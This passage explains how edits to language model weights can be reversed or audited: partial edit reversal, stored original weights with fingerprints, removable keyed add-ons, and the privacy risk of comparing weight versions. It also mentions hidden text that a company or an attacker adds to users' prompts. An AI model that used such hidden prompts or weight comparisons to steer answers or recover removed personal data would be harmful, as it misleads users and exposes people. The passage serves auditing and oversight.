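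A model may also contain some edits worth keeping. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) weakened parts of the strongest patterns instead of removing them whole. In one test on GPT2-XL, 74% of the answers they wanted to keep stayed the same, compared with 21% when they removed the patterns entirely. The method works with a moderate number of edits, but someone must first identify which facts to reverse.

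### Keeping the original weights

Keeping a copy of the original model is much simpler. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The developer can detect any change to the weights, whichever method made it, by comparing fingerprints, and can undo every edit exactly by restoring the copy. To remove one edit out of ten, the developer can replay the other nine on the original, as with a GAM, and test the result again.

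Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, store each edit as a small add-on with its own key. The program activates an add-on only when the input's vector is close enough to that add-on's key, and deleting the key restores the original behavior. This makes edits almost as easy to separate as changes to different curves in a GAM. But Luo and colleagues tested the method only on small, older models, and an edit can fail if a user words the question so differently that the program doesn't find the key.

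A model's answers can be changed without changing its weights. As *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) points out, a company or an attacker can add text to a user's question before it reaches the model, and the user can't see the added text. An auditor therefore needs that text as well as a copy of the weights, as with Grok's altered instructions.

Keeping both versions of a model creates a privacy risk, however. Sun and colleagues showed that someone who can compare the weights before and after an edit can often work out what the edit was about. If a company edits out a person's phone number and publishes both versions, the difference may identify that person, and the older version may still output the number. The company should restrict access to the original and give outside auditors only its fingerprint.
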